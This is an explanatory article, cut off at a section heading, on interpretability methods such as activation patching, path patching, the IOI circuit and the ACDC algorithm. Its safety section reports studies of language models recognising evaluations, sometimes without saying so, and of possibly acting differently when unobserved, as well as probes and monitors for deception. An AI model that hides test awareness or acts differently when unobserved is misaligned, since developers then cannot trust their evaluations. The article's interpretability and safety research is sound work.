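# Activation patching, circuit discovery and causal abstraction as routes to safer transformers

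## What these methods look for inside a transformer, and why safety researchers want it

Activation patching, circuit discovery and causal abstraction are related methods for finding out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's internal computation in terms a person can follow. In all three, a researcher changes a value inside the network while it runs and records the effect on the output. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Transformers learn their procedures through training, which adjusts their numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes these procedures, so they come without an explanation of how they work. Much of the interest in the methods comes from AI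 safety, where researchers hope that knowing how a model produces a behaviour will help them foresee or correct dangerous ones.

### From tokens to logits

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with "18" or some higher number. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that the model's layers update in turn. Each layer has several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these components computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position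 into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each token so far, mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. The last position in the example can receive information from "17" only through attention heads. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down.

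Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that later circuit research uses. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that components have added so far. At layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

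where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$. Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer, so each head makes its own separate addition. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, justify the omission on the ground that for any fixed input the rescaling mostly just reweights the contributions.

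### The network as a graph

A component in layer 9 receives the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP in the layers below, so a researcher can treat each term as a separate connection. The network is then a computational graph, with components as nodes and these connections as edges, which can join layers that are far apart. The shortest path runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, without passing through any head or MLP. Elhage and colleagues note that this path can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

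The code that runs a model computes only the running total, not the individual edges of the graph. The graph still represents the arithmetic accurately, and it lets an experimenter alter what one head passes to one later MLP while every other component receives the original value. Because heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to the sums that reach them, finding out which edges matter requires experiments as well as inspection of the graph.

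A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. For the example about the war, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found early components in GPT-2 Small that respond to "17" and later ones that raise the logits of numbers above it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a search algorithm, ACDC, which on this task kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier manual work had found. A circuit depends on which prompts the researchers choose to define the behaviour, and on whether they treat a whole attention head, a single neuron or a head at one token position as a node. A circuit for comparing years therefore does not show what the same heads do on other text.

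To judge a circuit, a researcher disables everything outside it and compares the output that remains with the full model's. Conmy and colleagues make the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two are equal for every token, and it grows as the circuit gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the full model. If only two continuations were possible and the full model gave them 90% and 10%, a circuit that gave them 85% and 15% would score about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that gave 50% to each would score about 0.37.

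A more obvious measure is the logit difference, the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of a chosen wrong one. However, a circuit can overshoot the logit difference of the model it is supposed to reproduce. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the name of the person who receives a bottle of milk. The circuit earlier researchers described has a logit difference of 3.55, but during a single run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. KL divergence counts departures in both directions as errors and doesn't require specifying the right answer in advance. Conmy and colleagues call it the "least flawed" metric they tried, though it did less well on one of their tasks.

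### Information that is present and information that is used

Probing is an older way to look inside a network, and it takes less compute. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's activations. If a probe can tell from the activations in layer 20 whether a sentence is true, then layer 20 contains that information, but the model's output may not depend on it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, then test those hypotheses further, for example with interventions.

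*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero. It gives the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs. The first hidden value also seems to record the first input. It is 0 or −0.34 when that input is 0, and 0.94 or 0.60 when it is 1, so a probe with a cut-off at 0.3 would always identify the input correctly.

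An intervention can test whether the first hidden value plays the part of the first input. We copy that value from the run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60, into the run on (0, 1), where the second hidden value is 0.94. If the first hidden value did play that part, the network would now answer as if both inputs were 1. Instead, it computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers "false", because part of the first input's influence runs through the second hidden value, which the swap left unchanged. The network's perfect behaviour and the perfect probe did not reveal this.

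Language models show a related gap between what their activations contain and what they output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that set one key to a word such as "apple" and a second key to another word, put filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. In trials where Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, named a wrong candidate after stretches of 256 filler tokens, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

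Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe relies on with those that affect the model's answer. They took a probe that reads truth or falsehood from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke those activations down into 16,384 features, each a direction that is active on only some inputs. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the shared features moved the model's output distribution by just 0.11 nats on average, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain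 the flips. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to about 12% against 8.5%, so its size is less certain than its direction.

Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects (overwriting their activations with values from another run) flipped the prediction, although a probe could read little from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. The paper also identifies a limit of interventions, which show that an activation matters but not what information it carries.

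A correlation is enough for some purposes. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a monitor would still help catch mechanisms that cause deception even if it could not distinguish them from features that merely recognise it, because it would flag both. But someone who wants to remove those mechanisms has to distinguish them from the features.

### The case for safety

Developers mostly check a model by testing its behaviour, but these tests can mislead them if the model behaves differently when it is unobserved. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. For a random pair of one evaluation and one real conversation, the models' answers rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning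 it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked (45.5% against 12.5%) but brought the subject up unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. This shows only that the distinction is present inside the models. To learn whether it changes what a model does, a researcher has to intervene on it.

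Researchers have hoped that reverse engineering would help with such problems since they first pictured transformers as graphs. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers were still discovering problematic behaviours in large models years after training them, and that a systematic account of the computation might explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

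Conmy and colleagues make their safety case in a short impact statement at the end of the paper. They write that better interpretability may allow people to predict emergent properties (abilities or tendencies that nobody designed in), to understand and control behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, and to find and fix errors. The paper doesn't test any of these hopes for the field. They also warn that the biggest effect might be more capable AI systems or more misuse, since someone who understands a network's internals could steer it towards harm, but they judge that the benefits of transparency outweigh this risk. They say that ACDC itself "isn't mature enough" for applications where a model's exact behaviour matters to society.

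Geiger and colleagues open their paper with a bolder claim. If a readable symbolic algorithm faithfully explains a network, meaning roughly that the two respond alike to matching interventions, then the explanation "can provide guarantees about how the model will behave". If no such algorithm does, there may be reason to doubt that the model is safe. But the formal definition requires a match on every input and every intervention, which researchers can check exhaustively only in very small systems. A match may also fail only because the researcher looked in the wrong place. The little network above fails when the experimenter swaps its first hidden value, but passes when the experimenter swaps a rotated combination of its two hidden values. The paper's experiments test whether pairs of objects are equal and whether one sentence entails another, tasks not closely related to safety. Barez and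 colleagues say that, across the field, the step from mechanistic understanding to safer systems is "largely untested".

Researchers have proposed four ways that step might happen. The first is diagnosis, which means finding the components that cause an unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving a user or complying with a harmful request. The second is repair, which means changing those components so that the behaviour stops but the model keeps its other abilities. The third is a guarantee, which would use the mechanism to establish how the model behaves on a whole class of inputs, including untested ones. The fourth is an audit, in which investigators examine a model's internals for concealed aims or dangerous capabilities, usually before its developer releases it.

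The four routes require different amounts of evidence. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An incomplete diagnosis can still be useful, and a partial repair may be better than none. But a single missed pathway can make a guarantee false, or the conclusion of an audit meant to clear a model.

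## Activation patching

Swapping hidden values in the two-input network was an activation patching experiment small enough to do by hand. The operation is the same in a language model, but the experimenter must choose which prompts to use, how to measure the change and which run to copy from. Each choice can alter which components appear to matter.

### One experiment, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual version with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", whose correct completion is "Rome". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The model then runs three times.

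1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher caches (stores) the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, the researcher overwrites its output with the cached value from the clean run, and the later layers carry on from there.

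If the third run favours "Paris" more than the second did, the copied activation carries information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones have this effect. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. In larger models, gradient-based estimates can replace most of the patched runs.

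The usual score starts from the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers normalise it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The patch recovers 2 of the 8 points, so $R$ is 0.25. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

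Two other metrics are common. One is the rise in the probability of "Paris" between the corrupted and the patched run. The other uses the KL divergence and measures how much closer the patch brings the whole output distribution to that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

### Two origins

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, and indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. Vig and colleagues treat an edit to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

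Their example concerns gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To find the direct effect, they change the word and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can run the same model with and without an intervention, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In a related test on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

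Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same operation in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* while asking a different question, whether a network carries out a stated algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and store their sum at some location. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activation at that location into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the guess is right, the network should now answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Mediation analysis measures the size of an effect, whereas an interchange intervention tests a prediction made in advance, so it can also support a claim about what the activation represents.

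### What to write in the activation's place

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary if a component's output is normally close to some other value, and later components may rely on that value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, so they used mean ablation, which inserts the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies among those prompts and keeps what they share. But the average may be a value that no real prompt produces. Copying the activation from one other prompt, often called resample ablation, avoids this.

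Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching between matched prompts to ablation in most situations, because an ablated component may matter for many reasons. For example, the prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, concerns a location and mentions a particular landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt traces the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. But patching only detects what differs between the prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same of Joe Biden, patching will miss the components that establish that the answer should be a country, even if they are essential to answering correctly.

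Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in a 2022 study of factual recall. They found that the effects of MLPs were concentrated in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and the peak MLP effect was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped a name.

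### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known use of these tools is Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of prompts, and the average logit difference across all prompts was 3.56. The researchers then made corrupted prompts by replacing the three mentions with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and neither original name was the right answer.

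An ordinary patch affects every later component, so it cannot show which connections matter. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B only adjusts the strength of the signal. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. It tests the connection from a sender (one head) to a receiver (an input of a later head, or the final residual stream).

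1. Run the model on both prompts and cache all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output overwritten by its corrupted value. Freeze every other head at its clean value, so that the change cannot travel through them, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

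The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the final residual stream as receiver, greatly reduced the logit difference. (The first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head.) These heads attend mostly to "Mary". To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the representations of names through each head's weights. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference.

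To find what directs the name movers' attention, the researchers next made the receiver the query, the vector that determines where a head attends. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out, and patching them shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Tracing the circuit back one more step, the researchers found heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

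| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Register the same thing by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
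| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the output most once the name movers are gone |

Patching also helped to establish what information the S-Inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered prompts, some with different names and some with the names in swapped positions. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the opposite one. The model therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on which name it was.

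If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating the right answer should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The study also leaves the MLPs largely unexplained. Disabling any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model fail.

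### How the set-up changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda searched for the same heads with ordinary one-head patching and varied the set-up. They first corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which traces which name is repeated, and detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, which traces the names themselves, almost every variant detected all three.

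Gaussian noise disrupted the model's attention as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise on the second "John" they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping names wherever the prompts allow it.

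The choice of metric also affects which heads activation patching identifies. In one set of corrupted runs, which swapped the names, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Negative name mover head 11.10 therefore did not stand out from the other heads when effects were measured by probability, though it did when they were measured by logit difference. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head stood out by that measure. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

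They trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit. This raises the logit difference and looks like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### Noising and denoising

The Eiffel Tower experiment copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. This method, called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues mostly did the reverse, putting corrupted values into a clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

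Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact relation between them. Let $Y$ be the output score. The first subscript shows whether the component has its clean value (1) or its corrupted value (0), and the second shows the same for the information that bypasses it. In a transformer there is always such a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier results past every component. Then

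$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{pure indirect effect}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, which is what the component contributes when everything around it is corrupted. Noising measures the same quantity plus an interaction, which is how much the contribution changes when the surroundings are clean. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect", a name that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave to the pure one, so the term needs care across papers.)

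Two toy circuits, in which every value is 0 or 1, show how much the measures can differ. The OR circuit outputs 1 if either the component or its bypass is 1, and the AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are.

| Circuit | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Noising effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

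Noising misses the component in the OR circuit because the bypass compensates for it, and denoising misses it in the AND circuit because restoring only one of two necessary inputs does not change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda described both cases in 2024. The newer paper adds a quantity that can be computed for a real component from four model runs.

It also proves what controls the interaction's size. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, then

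$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output score over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero, or if the score responds to the residual stream along a straight line. Prompts that differ only slightly keep both changes small, and so they limit the interaction.

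### How often the two measures disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head on five tasks, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one singular or plural word. It was 0.603 for gender bias and 0.513 for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new ones, a fall due to the corruption alone, since the model and task were the same. The correlation was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

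Each ranking misses part of the IOI circuit, whose groups of heads Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. With three new names as the corruption, name mover 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, 2.58 points of logit difference. Its interaction is −2.28, so its effect under noising is only 0.29, which ranks 12th. Name mover 9.6 falls from 2nd by pure effect to 142nd by noising, among the heads that seem to harm the answer. Negative interactions also mask the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0), which rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by pure effect but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by noising.

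Ranking by pure effect fails on other heads. S-Inhibition head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by pure effect. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by pure effect. These heads detect a repeated name and pass that information to later heads. In a corrupted run with no repeated name, restoring just one of these heads changes almost nothing, because the later heads have other inputs that conflict with the restored signal.

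Components also interact, so the effects of ablating them separately need not add up to the effect of ablating them together. In the year task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other. On IOI, ablating all 144 heads lowers the score less (3.68 points) than ablating just the 26 in the circuit (4.75), because the heads outside the circuit help when it is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

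Some researchers test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a system called Tracr compiles from short programs, because the true circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 such models and found practically none in 99 of them. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so most effects add. A method can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on the interactions that scramble rankings in trained ones.

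The paper recommends reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. This takes one extra patched run for a single component, but for groups the number of possible combinations doubles with every component added. The interactions in IOI were interpretable partly because the roles of the heads were already known. The same numbers would be hard to interpret in a model that spreads a function over many components.

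### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they disabled all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found later layers compensating for ablated ones in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect on ordinary text across several model sizes and families. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 70% in the Hydra study, so ablating a component had only about 30% of the effect it would have had without compensation.

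Much of this may be reduced suppression rather than a backup component switching on. The two negative name movers lower the logits of names that earlier heads have already promoted. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads have less to suppress, and the score recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in IOI to them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) further argues that the opposition is always present in the intact model and that ablation only exposes it.

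Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found mixed evidence that backup heads compensate for ablated name movers. Head 10.2 appears to, since its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when they are ablated. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. These results do not strictly conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured only each head's direct effect on the output, after mean ablation. Still, a negative interaction with the rest of the model is weak evidence that a head stands in for any particular group of heads.

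Finding such heads requires removing components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores each head by how much its effect grows after the three name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time under this score, compared with 60% under ordinary one-at-a-time ablation, which is barely better than chance. The method needs the primary heads as its starting point, so it extends a circuit someone has already partly found.

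### What a single result licenses

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron's clean value brings "Prize" back, because that value already includes the information the head copied. The result therefore doesn't show that the neuron is the only component involved. Successful denoising shows only that, on prompts like these and with everything else corrupted, the restored value is enough to move the output towards the clean answer.

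Noising in the same example identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because the model no longer gives the right answer when any one of them is corrupted. This is evidence that the model needs each of them when the rest of it is intact. Showing what a component represents requires further evidence, such as the attention patterns and the copying test that Wang and colleagues used for the name movers.

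Patching supports the weakest conclusions when the output doesn't change. In the Nobel example, the head carries half of the relevant information, yet restoring it alone has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing. This is a counterexample to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts and explains an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Noising a component can also leave the output unchanged if a backup compensates for it. To rule out that a component contributes to a dangerous behaviour, an investigator would have to patch it in both directions, with several kinds of corrupted prompt, and together with the components that might compensate for it.

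## ACDC: automating the search for a circuit

GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges between its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, counting the inputs that set where a head attends and what it copies separately. That is too many to test by hand. The researchers who mapped the IOI circuit followed the connections that looked important and left most of the others untested. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, tests every edge in turn and deletes those that the behaviour does not seem to need. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), still lists ACDC among current methods.

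### The workflow in earlier studies

Conmy and colleagues first looked at how earlier teams had found circuits, and identified three steps that the teams had in common:

1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and pick a metric for how well the model performs.
2. Decide how finely to divide the network, for example into whole attention heads and MLPs, into single neurons, or into heads at particular token positions.
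3. Patch repeatedly, usually working back from the output, to remove every component and connection that the behaviour does not need.

Researchers often repeat the steps with different prompts or a finer division until they are satisfied with the explanation. ACDC automates only the third step.

The Greater-Than task shows what the steps involve. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns in place of "war". They left out start years like 1700, which GPT-2 normally reads as a single token and so would never complete in two halves. If $s$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ is the probability of end year $y$, their main metric is

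$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

The metric runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. For the corrupted prompts, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that receives this input raises the logits of all years after 01, including many that the original prompt rules out.

They then took whole heads and MLPs as nodes and used path patching to work backwards from the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects. An MLP has no direct access to earlier tokens, so they searched for heads that supply it with the start year, and found seven in layers 5 to 9. These heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position, where MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the logits of later years. When everything outside this circuit ran on the 01 prompts, the model still scored 72.7%, or 89.5% of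 its original performance. When only the circuit ran on them, the score fell to −36.6%.

If each node in such a circuit is a whole MLP, the circuit can't show how the neurons inside it work together. Hanna and colleagues had to study the neurons of MLP 10 separately to learn that no single neuron computes "greater than", but the ten most important roughly do when their contributions are added.

### The algorithm

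ACDC takes as input the choices from the first two steps and a threshold $\tau$ that controls how much it prunes. $G$ is the full graph, and $H$ is the subgraph that remains at any point.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and cache the output of every component. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Start at the output node and consider its incoming edges one at a time, from the latest layer to the earliest.
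3. For each edge, give the receiving component the sender's corrupted value, leave the rest of $H$ as it is, and measure the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, delete the edge, which then carries its corrupted value for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move back to the next component and repeat, until every component has had its turn.

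The test for deleting the edge from $w$ to $v$ is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{w\to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A component that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output, so its incoming edges automatically pass this test and ACDC removes them too.

In this example with invented numbers, an early head A feeds a later head B, and both feed the output, which makes three nodes and three edges. (Both heads also read the token embeddings, but we leave those edges alone.) The threshold is 0.05.

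| Edge tested | KL before | KL with the edge corrupted | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Delete |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Keep |

The remaining circuit runs from A through B to the output, and its divergence from the full model is 0.02. ACDC applies the threshold to the increase from each deletion, not to the total. If corrupting the last edge had raised the divergence from 0.02 to 0.06, ACDC would have deleted the edge, because the increase of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.05 even though the total is above it. Over thousands of edges, these small increases can add up.

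The search needs one patched run per edge for each batch of prompts, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. On the IOI task, one search took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU with a simplified graph, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges in a finer graph sometimes took several hours. Later methods reduce this time by estimating the effects from gradients.

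### When two components do the same job

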